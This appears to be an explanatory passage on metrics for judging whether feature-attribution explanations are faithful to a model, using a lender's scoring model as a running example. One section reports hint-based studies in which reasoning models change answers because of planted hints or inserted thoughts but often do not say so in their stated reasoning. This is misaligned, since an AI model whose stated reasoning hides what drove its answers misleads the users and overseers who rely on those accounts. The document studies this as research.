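Comparing A and B with another method's explanation can break the tie, but only if that method has information from elsewhere. Multiplying the coefficients by the applicant's values favours A, but this requires reading the coefficients from the model. The attribution (2, 2, 1) is equally far from A and B, so it doesn't break the tie.

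Exact copies are an extreme case, but correlated columns are common and cause a milder form of the same problem. If x1 and x2 differed for one applicant in a hundred, only those applicants could provide evidence against B, and an average over all the records might hardly change. The lender's records contain no such applicants, so an evaluator who wants to tell A from B without reading the coefficients has to invent one and run the model on it.

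## What do tests that alter the input show?

Running the unaltered model on an invented applicant is a level III test. Dembinsky and colleagues place seven groups at this level. In the largest, with 75 papers, the evaluator removes features in the order the explanation ranks them.

### Completeness

The simplest test replaces the whole input with the baseline and checks whether the attributions account for the entire change in the output:

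sum of attributions = f(input) − f(baseline).

Explanations A, (4, 0, 1), and B, (0, 4, 1), both pass because their values add up to the applicant's 5 points. An explanation of (−95, 0, 100) would pass for the same reason.

Sarpong and Commey point out that methods built to satisfy completeness pass this test trivially. Integrated gradients is one of them, so passing is almost no evidence in its favour. A method can also fail the test without being faulty. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, give the example of the plain gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes and is not meant to divide up the total. For an applicant with the values (2, 2, 1), the lender's model gives a score of 9. Every number in the gradient, (4, 0, 1), is correct, but they add up to only 5.

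### Deletion and insertion

Deletion tests the ranking of the features. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral value, such as 0 or the average colour, and record the model's output.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until none is left.
4. Plot the outputs and calculate the area under the curve.

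With n features and outputs s0, s1, ..., sn, the area is

area = [(s0 + s1)/2 + (s1 + s2)/2 + ... + (sn−1 + sn)/2] / n.

A small area is good because removing the features that matter should make the output fall early. Insertion starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a large area is good. Here are both tests for the applicant who scored 5.

| Test | Explanation | Order | Model's scores | Area |
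|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A | x1, x3, x2 | 5, 1, 0, 0 | 1.17 |
| Deletion | B | x2, x3, x1 | 5, 5, 4, 0 | 3.83 |
| Insertion | A | x1, x3, x2 | 0, 4, 5, 5 | 3.83 |
| Insertion | B | x2, x3, x1 | 0, 0, 1, 5 | 1.17 |

A does better on both. Removing x1 lowers the score by 4 and removing x2 doesn't change it, which is what A predicts and the opposite of what B predicts.

These tests have many versions. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 steps per picture and fills the gaps with the average colour of the dataset. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) fills them with random numbers. For text, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step and records how often the model's answer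 flips. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, which would be 2.67 for A and −2.67 for B.

Because only the order of the features counts, an explanation that ranks them correctly gets full marks even if its numbers are badly wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues also warn that removing a feature may have no effect if another feature carries the same information. Suppose the lender's model computed 4·max(x1, x2) + x3, using whichever income column was larger. Removing either column alone would leave the score at 5, but removing both would lower it by 4 points.

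### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric that tests the numbers as well as the order. The evaluator draws many random changes to the input and compares the effect that the explanation predicts with the effect on the model:

infidelity = average of (I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

Here x is the input, I is the list of amounts subtracted from its features, and φ is the explanation, expressed as an effect per unit of each feature. I·φ means I1·φ1 + I2·φ2 + I3·φ3. The lender's applicant has the value 1 for every feature, so φ equals the attributions.

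If the evaluator sets one feature at a time to 0, A predicts every change correctly and has an infidelity of 0. B predicts no change for x1, but the score falls by 4. It also predicts a fall of 4 for x2, but the score does not change. Its infidelity is the mean of the squared errors, (16 + 16 + 0)/3, or about 10.7.

The result depends on which changes the evaluator chooses. Setting every input to 0 at once turns infidelity into the completeness test, and A and B tie. They also tie if the evaluator always sets x1 and x2 to 0 together, which might seem more sensible because they are always equal in the records.

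Yeh and colleagues proved that many well-known methods are each the best possible for some choice of changes. The gradient is best for tiny changes to single features, and the Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, is best for a certain random choice of subsets of features. Researchers who choose the changes for a benchmark therefore partly decide which method will score best. For pictures, Yeh and colleagues recommend removing square patches, because the neighbours of a single missing pixel still reveal most of what it showed.

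A related metric uses correlation instead of squared error. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* computes it by removing 100 random sets of 7,526 values, each about 5% of a picture, and correlating the sum of each set's attributions with the resulting drop in the prediction.

### Stability

Stability metrics also alter the input, but they compare explanations with each other. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation within a small distance r of the input:

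max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Local Lipschitz stability, an older variant, divides each change in the explanation by the change in the input that caused it, and takes the largest ratio.

A method that explains every applicant as A does and one that explains every applicant as B does also score the same here. With r set to 0.1, both have a max-sensitivity of 0.4 and a largest ratio of 4. As with consistency, a program that gives everyone the same explanation gets a perfect score, so Yeh and colleagues recommend lowering sensitivity only in moderation. They found that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs usually lowered its infidelity as well as its sensitivity, at least until the averaging went too far.

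Explanations for similar inputs should sometimes differ, for instance when an applicant just above the threshold and one just below it get different decisions. Some versions of the metric therefore compare only inputs with the same prediction. Others search for a small change to the input that alters the explanation but not the prediction, which tests how easily somebody could manipulate the explanation.

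### Applicants who cannot exist

Deletion distinguished A from B by running the lender's model on (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). No applicant can have either set of values, because the two income columns are always equal. Researchers call such inputs off-distribution because they are unlike any the model receives in training or use. A photograph with a thousand grey pixels scattered over it is another example.

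The main objection to deletion and its relatives is that a model's behaviour on these inputs may have little to do with its behaviour on real ones. Suppose the lender had trained a slightly different model,

f′ = 4·x1 + x3 − 6·|x1 − x2|.

The last term is 0 whenever the two columns are equal, so f′ gives every real applicant the same score as f. A third model, f″, subtracts 6 points for each unit by which x1 exceeds x2, and nothing if x2 is larger. It also gives every real applicant the same score as f. But the altered applicants get very different scores.

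| Applicant | f | f′ | f″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1, 1, 1) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| x1 removed (0, 1, 1) | 1 | −5 | 1 |
| x2 removed (1, 0, 1) | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Both removed (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With f, removing x2 leaves the applicant's score unchanged. With f′, removing x2 lowers the score by 6 points and removing x1 lowers it by 10. With f″, removing x2 lowers it by 6 and removing x1 by only 4, so B now gets the better deletion score, −0.17 against 1.17 for A. A term that has never changed any applicant's score has reversed the verdict on an applicant's explanation.

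Whether f′ relies on x2 depends on what somebody wants to know. An engineer who asks what would happen if the x2 column stopped updating needs the answer 6, which the deletion test provides. That answer is faithful to the model because the term is part of it. For an applicant who asks what their income contributed, the last row of the table is relevant, because a real change in income would change both columns. There the contribution is 4 in all three models. Telling this applicant that x2 was worth 6 points would describe a penalty for mismatched records that they were never close to incurring.

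AXE's rule of throwing out all off-distribution evidence is therefore too strict. Without that evidence, nobody could tell f from f′ by running them, and columns do become misaligned in real databases. But a deletion score means little unless the evaluator says what replaced the missing features and whether such an input could arise.

### Is a fall in the output ambiguous?

The usual objection to these tests comes from Hooker and colleagues (2019), who argued that when performance falls after features are removed, nobody can tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input is responsible. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reply in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model, because replacing the features is what changed the prediction. Asking what the model would have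 done if the input had been familiar, they argue, means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

Hase and colleagues still think off-distribution inputs are a problem, but for a different reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its training data. On inputs unlike that data, a network's behaviour depends heavily on unintended factors, such as its random initial weights. They call explanations based on such inputs "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people think they convey.

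Their example is a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the evaluator replaces it with a mask token, so every test compares the prediction for the word with the prediction for the mask. The mask never appeared in training, so the model could not have learned anything about it. The lender's models have the same problem, since f′ could not have learned from any record to subtract 6 points rather than 60.

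This argument seems right about what people expect. Under the same argument, the deletion test still correctly shows what the model does, so an engineer who wants to know that can keep using the test.

### How much the replacement matters

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test for more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image network, using over 2,000 photographs. They filled the deleted areas in different ways, including noise, fixed colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods varied greatly with the filling, so a researcher could choose a filling that made a favoured method look good.

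They also proved that, for linear models, which methods score best depends on how the evaluator alters the features. If the evaluator sets features to zero, methods that take a feature's value into account, such as integrated gradients, get the best deletion scores. If the evaluator adds random noise instead, methods that use only the slope score best. For an applicant with the values (0.1, 0.1, 1), setting x1 to zero lowers the score by 0.4 points and setting x3 to zero lowers it by 1, so x3 should come first. But the same amount of noise moves the score four times as much when added to x1 as when added to x3, so under noise x1 should come before x3.

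Insertion gave steadier rankings across 11 fillings, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring. About 80% of the insertion score built up while the picture was still far from any real photograph, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from steps where the picture was still close to one. They suggest that insertion mostly rewards methods for quickly making the picture look natural, whatever the filling.

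Other results are also hard to interpret because a poor score can reflect either a poor explanation or a poor test. Wang and Wang masked pixels in photographs and found that a network's accuracy fell faster when the pixels were masked in random order than in the order given by Grad-CAM. Random masking scatters holes across the whole picture, which may be why accuracy fell faster. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution*, SHAP and another method, MAPLE, had lower average insertion scores than random attributions.

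### Filling the gaps more realistically

One repair leaves the model unchanged and makes the altered inputs look more natural. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) propose a version called ROAD ("remove and debias") in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. ROAD replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise to make the filled pixels harder to recognise.

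Rong and colleagues had noticed that when a removed area is filled with a uniform colour, the shape of the patch can reveal the picture's class. They trained a network to classify small pictures from only the outlines of the removed areas, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full pictures. This leak mainly distorts tests that retrain the model, but a visible patch is also a sign of an unnatural input.

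ROAD was tested by ranking eight attribution methods twice, first removing the most important pixels first and then the least important first. When the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.01, practically no agreement. With ROAD, the correlation was 0.58. ROAD's rankings also largely matched those from retraining with the same filling (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders). Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds for the standard retraining test.

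The gain in consistency is large, but two tests can agree and both be wrong. In the lender's model, the most realistic value for a missing x2 is the value of x1, and vice versa. If the evaluator fills the gaps that way, removing either column alone changes nothing, and the deletion scores for both A and B are 5, 5, 4, 0. The test now produces the same result for f, f′ and f″, but it no longer distinguishes the true explanation from the false one.

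Picard and colleagues found a milder form of this trade-off in real networks. None of the existing fillings they tried both removed information and kept the picture close to real data, and software that paints in plausible content did not solve the problem. They propose a filling made for the model under test, a synthetic picture in which the network's second-to-last layer detects nothing. This improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* takes the more modest precaution of reporting results for two fillings.

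### Making the model used to gaps

The other repair is to train a model on inputs with gaps, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each text to the training data, with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. They call this counterfactual training. Across six datasets, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

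Retraining the models also changed the scores of their explanations. Hase and colleagues measured comprehensiveness, the fall in a model's confidence when the evaluator removes the words that an explanation selects. On one question-answering dataset, explanations found by trying many random selections and keeping the best scored 55.8 points with ordinary models and 31.6 with retrained ones. Hase and colleagues conclude that explanations of ordinary models look better partly because it is easy to find a text with missing words that sends the model's confidence to an extreme.

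*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to existing models. The method trains a copy of the model further on inputs with random gaps, up to a fixed share of the input. It then removes a random selection of the features that the explanation ranks highest, up to the same share, and measures the effect on the copy.

They took explanations from an established method and replaced growing proportions of them with noise, so they knew part of the correct answer, the ranking from least noisy to noisiest. Under a good metric, removal should have a smaller effect as the noise increases, giving a correlation of −1 between noise and effect. These are the overall results for image networks.

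| Pictures | Explanation method | Ordinary removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SmoothGrad Squared | −0.69 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Grad-CAM | −0.97 | −1.00 |

In the second row, the ordinary test ranked the explanations nearly backwards, while F-Fidelity got the order mostly right. On short film reviews, the ordinary test already scored −1.00, so there was no room for improvement. The experiment assumes that the original explanations were good enough for noise to make them worse. It also tests whether a metric can detect random damage, but B's fault is not random.

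The more serious drawback is that F-Fidelity tests explanations on a copy of the model, not the model itself. Hase and colleagues had criticized an earlier proposal for the same reason, since its separate evaluation model may not use features as the original does. A copy of the lender's model trained on records with random gaps would learn to use x2 whenever x1 was missing, because that is the best way to predict the score. An explanation that credited x2 would then do well, although the deployed model f ignores x2.

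F-Fidelity therefore belongs with the ex-situ metrics of level IV, even though the evaluator also alters inputs. ROAD remains in-situ, and counterfactual training can be either. If a bank trains its model this way from the start and then deploys it, it can run the test on the same model that assesses its applicants, with a small loss of accuracy. A bank with a finished model would have to replace it to do the same.

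Even an ideal deletion or insertion score has a narrow meaning. According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a high insertion score shows that the retained pixels are enough to produce the model's confidence along the sequence of images tested. Changing the order of removal, or what fills the removed pixels, produces a different sequence.

### Hints and stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, works as an explanation in words, and it has no attributions from which an evaluator could make a ranking. Researchers therefore add something to the input instead of removing it:

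1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is

acknowledgement rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all changed answers).

The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), it used six types of hint and found that when a hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In most cases, the reasoning gave other grounds for the answer.

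Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint and was only 35.5% for consistency hints and 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

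These numbers are inexact because they depend on what each study counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so comparing studies that use different classifiers is risky. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared models within one study and found that reasoning models mention the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models do.

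A hint test is in-situ because the evaluator changes only the prompt. A deletion test uses altered inputs to evaluate the explanation of the original input, but in a hint test the model writes a new explanation for the altered prompt, and the evaluator scores that instead of the model's reasoning for the original question. A hospital that finds an acknowledgement rate of 80% therefore knows how its model tends to report planted hints, but can only infer how it reports influences in ordinary prompts.

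The score also covers only whether the reasoning mentions using the hint. Reasoning that does so may still misdescribe everything else, and the rate excludes cases where the hint did not change the answer. Hints are ordinary text, so they are probably less unusual as input for a language model than a grey patch is for an image network, but few real prompts contain a leaked answer key.

Evaluators also have to say which text they assessed, because many models produce a reasoning trace and then a separate answer for the user, which may include its own justification. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the answers. A user who sees only the answer gets a much less candid explanation than the figure for traces suggests.

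*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) puts the hint in the trace instead of the prompt, by inserting a thought such as "I should avoid Lincoln". The models largely complied. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the influence of plausible thoughts 35.3% of the time and of extreme thoughts 5.1% of the time. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the rates were 14.2% and 1.0%. These rates measure disclosure in the model's account of its own trace, so they do not contradict higher rates for traces that acknowledge a hint in the prompt.

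*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions instead of planting hints. If a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question swaps the rivers, at least one of the two arguments it gives cannot be a good account of why it answered as it did. The study found such cases even in reasoning models, though less often. This method is closer to normal use, but it detects only reasoning that leads to a contradiction.

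Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), as reported in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), object that all such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside. This objection limits what passing a test can prove more than what failing one can. If adding a hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions the hint, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer, regardless of how the model works inside.

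## What do tests that alter the model measure?

At level IV, an evaluator changes the model and observes the effect on its accuracy or explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues list six groups of such metrics. Three retrain the model on reduced data, two scramble its weights or training labels, and one adjusts the weights slightly.

### Remove and retrain

Retraining began as a response to the off-distribution inputs that deletion tests create by leaving gaps. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a new model on inputs with the same gaps. They called the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

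1. Train a network, and use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed.

A method scores better the more steeply accuracy falls. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues removed pixels at random, and removed the edges found by a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that marks sharp changes in brightness. Neither procedure uses the network, so an explanation method should beat both.

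They tested 18 methods and variants on three collections of photographs: ImageNet (objects and animals), Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). Each accuracy figure is an average over five networks. On ImageNet, randomly removing 90% of the pixels reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures with missing pixels.

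Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative values on the way back through the network) all scored worse than random removal on every dataset and at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of 15 noisy copies of a picture, was no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods left gaps scattered across the picture.

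The poor results may be partly due to the leak that Rong and colleagues found, in which the shape of the removed area reveals the picture's class. A retrained network can learn to use these shapes, but randomly scattered gaps give no hint of the class.

Later experiments found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), integrated gradients again did badly and Grad-CAM did well. Comparing eight methods took 120 rounds of training, and the researchers left out ImageNet because it would have required too much computation. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that retrained networks lost no accuracy until 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation were removed. Grad-CAM slightly outscored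 the researchers' own method, and they suspected that its smooth heatmaps gave it an advantage. When they smoothed their own heatmaps, the difference almost disappeared.

### Why A and B tie again

Suppose the lender's model, f = 4·x1 + x3, fits the outcomes in the lender's records perfectly, and x3 varies independently of income. One method ranks the columns in explanation A's order (x1, x3, x2), and another ranks them in explanation B's order (x2, x3, x1). An evaluator deletes columns from the records in each order and fits a new model after every deletion.

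| Columns deleted | New model, A's order | New model, B's order | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4·x2 + x3 | 4·x1 + x3 | None for either |
| 2 | 4·x2 + constant | 4·x1 + constant | The same for both |
| 3 | Constant | Constant | The same for both |

If x1 is deleted, the new model learns the same rule from x2, and if x2 is deleted, it keeps using x1. So accuracy does not fall after the first deletion, and A and B tie at every later step, although only A correctly describes the lender's model.

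The ordinary deletion test distinguished them because the evaluator ran f itself on a record without x1. ROAR does not use f once the rankings exist. If the lender had deployed 4·x2 + x3 instead, the table would be the same, but B would be the true explanation.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model used for evaluation is not the one that produced the explanations, and that redundant features can hide a loss. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features very probably informed the original model. They also expect redundancy to show up as a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy of the information is removed. For the lender, that drop comes at the same step for A and B.

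A fall in accuracy can also mislead. Suppose x2 holds an applicant's exact income, x1 holds the same figure rounded to the nearest thousand, and repayment depends on the exact figure. The deployed model still uses only x1. A new model trained without x1 loses no accuracy, because it can use x2, but one trained without x2 is less accurate, so B would score better than A.

Hooker and colleagues advise evaluators to blank out, before retraining, any inputs that the model is known to ignore. If the evaluator blanks out x2, deleting x1 does lower accuracy, and A ranks above B. But anyone who knows that f ignores x2 already knows that B is wrong.

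Retraining measures how much information about the outcome remains in the data, whereas fidelity concerns which of that information one trained model uses. *GANMEX* (2020), which used ROAR to compare methods, notes that the score reflects a series of retrained models and is therefore more informative about the key features of the dataset. In Chen and colleagues' terms, ROAR tests whether an explanation is true to the data. A biologist looking for genes that carry information about a disease may want such an explanation, but an applicant disputing a decision wants to know which information the model used.

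### A check on artificial data

The same distinction affects an experiment that Hooker and colleagues offer in support of ROAR. They generated data with 16 features, only 4 of which contained information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as it would if the order were good, but with retraining it stayed level until the informative features were removed. They concluded that ROAR was far better at detecting a bad ranking than removing features without retraining.

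They generated each record x and its label as

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with the label depending on whether z is above 0.

Here a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers, and only the first 4 numbers in a are not zero. The signal z therefore reaches only 4 features, but the disturbance η reaches all 16 and is much stronger. A good linear model will use the other 12 features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. The least-squares weights are in fact proportional to

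a − c·d, where c = (a·d)/(d·d + 0.01),

and these are generally not zero for the 12 features without signal. The original model relied on those features, so deleting them did real damage to it. The deletion test was right about the model, and ROAR was right about the data.

Another retraining metric in the review has a related problem. Salih and colleagues (2022) delete the top-ranked feature, retrain, explain the new model, and check how much the ranks of the remaining features change. Large changes count against the explanation method. For the lender, a correct method initially ranks x3 above x2 because f ignores x2. After the evaluator deletes x1, the new model is 4·x2 + x3, so a correct method ranks x2 above x3. This swap would count against the method even though both explanations are correct.

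### Smooth heatmaps score better

Song, Cha and Seo investigated the suspicion about smoothness in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) and presented an updated version at a workshop in 2026. They first removed pixels at random from photographs of 200 bird species, either in scattered gaps or as a single rectangle. These are the accuracies after retraining.

| Pixels removed | Scattered | One rectangle |
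|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither procedure uses the network, but the rectangle would look like a much better explanation under ROAR. This is probably because neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can make up for scattered missing pixels but not for a missing head or wing.

They then blurred the heatmaps of real explanation methods with two standard filters. A filter of this kind works on the heatmap alone, without using the network or the picture, so it cannot add information about the network. Song and colleagues prove this with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality:

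I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X).

A is the original heatmap, Ã is the blurred one, X is the picture, and Z is the network and the explanation method together. I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. ROAR instead approximately measures I(X′; Y), the information that the altered pictures X′ contain about the labels Y. Lower values count as better, and the inequality does not rule out that blurring lowers them.

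In practice, filtering usually improved the score. Across three datasets, nine kinds of heatmap and three levels of removal, one filter improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons and the other in 76. With ROAD, the version that fills gaps more realistically, the counts were 76 and 78. Some of the improvements were small, and results for Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already coarse, were inconclusive. Even without the filters, smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between kinds of heatmap.

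Averaging neighbouring pixels can remove random errors from a heatmap, so blurring may make it a better guide to important regions even though it adds no information. The blurring experiment therefore does not quite prove that the scores are wrong. The rectangle is stronger evidence, since it never contained any information about the network. Song and colleagues also construct a case with two features in which always naming the more informative one scores better than naming the one the model relies on. They do not want to discourage researchers from using ROAR, but they urge caution and recommend reporting the smoothness of the heatmaps alongside the scores.

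### Scrambling weights and labels

Randomisation tests address the more basic question of whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without any trained model. Such a heatmap can look convincing because objects have outlines. The paper proposed two randomisation tests.

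The first scrambles the weights:

1. Compute a heatmap for a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original, for instance by the rank correlation of their pixels.

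In another version they scrambled one layer at a time and left the rest intact.

In the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training pictures. It could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. The researchers then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

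Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their heatmaps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In its explanation of a bird photograph, the bird was still recognizable after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But many pixels that had counted for the label now counted against it, and when the comparison included these signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. Integrated gradients multiplies an average gradient by the input, so the outline of the input survives even if the gradient is random. Whether the method passes therefore depends on whether the evaluator ignores the signs, as Sundararajan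 and Taly pointed out in a 2018 reply.

A heatmap that stays the same when the network is randomized cannot help an engineer find a fault in the network. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanations are the same as with the real diagnoses, they do not depend on the relation between a scan and its diagnosis. The researchers limit this conclusion to tasks that depend on the model or the labels, and they describe the tests as checks to run before using a method, not as a final verdict on it.

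Passing means much less. Imagine a program that computes the lender's attributions correctly but then mixes up the two income columns, so it produces B instead of A. Scrambling the weights might turn the lender's model into

−2·x1 + 3·x2 + 0.5·x3.

For the applicant (1, 1, 1), the correct attributions change from (4, 0, 1) to (−2, 3, 0.5), and the faulty program's change from (0, 4, 1) to (3, −2, 0.5). Both methods pass. Only a program that returned (0, 4, 1) for every model would fail.

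Researchers still sometimes treat passing such a test as stronger evidence than it is. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces HiT, an image network that produces its own heatmaps. The researchers scrambled the network's weights layer by layer, found that the new heatmaps had low similarity to the originals, and concluded that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result shows that the heatmaps depend on the weights, but not that they highlight the right regions.

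### Does the choice of task decide the result?

Failing such a test can also be misleading. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random one may well do so too, since the picture contains nothing else. The two networks' heatmaps could then be similar and both be correct. ImageNet photographs, which often show a single centred object, may cause the same problem.

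They therefore designed tasks for which a trained network has to look somewhere that a random one has no reason to prefer:

- In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which pictures were incomplete.
- In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits. One network learned to name the digit and a second learned to name the added shape.
- In the third, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the one from a particular group of classes determined the label.

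In all three tasks, the heatmaps from guided backpropagation clearly differed between trained and random networks. In the last two, they also highlighted the correct object. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the original tests do not justify preferring plain gradients to guided backpropagation. They accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but suspect that this requirement is too weak to separate most methods.

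Their evidence is mostly example pictures. A few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never responds to what a network has learned, but not to show that the method is safe to use on ordinary photographs. If a hospital's heatmaps look the same for a trained network and a random one, its doctors cannot use them to tell the two networks apart, whatever the reason for the similarity.

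### Noise and half-scrambled networks

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began with two kinds of test that disagreed. In the first, they blurred the regions that each method ranked highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output among its inputs layer by layer, did much better than plain or integrated gradients. In the second, they scrambled the network's weights, and the gradient methods did better.

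They identify two causes. One is the way evaluators measure similarity. SSIM, a common index for comparing pictures, is a product that contains the factor

(2·covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C),

where A and B are matching patches of the two heatmaps and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, their covariance is 0 and the factor is close to 0. A program that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage that has nothing to do with fidelity.

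The other cause is that scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. The network is then g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower layers and g is the scrambled upper ones. If φ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it. A faithful heatmap should give that pixel no weight before or after the scrambling, so the two heatmaps should partly agree. In one of their examples, the surface of a lake was irrelevant both times.

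Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the chance that a group of weak signals will outweigh a group of strong ones after randomisation. If the groups are of equal size and one is at least ten times stronger, that chance is at most about 3%. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs before and after were still clearly correlated.

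Several of these researchers had helped develop LRP, one of the methods the test penalised, but their mathematical arguments don't depend on that. The disagreement between the tests is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, blurring parts of a photograph has its own problems. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether an explanation responds to the model. Among methods that respond, a bigger change doesn't indicate a better explanation.

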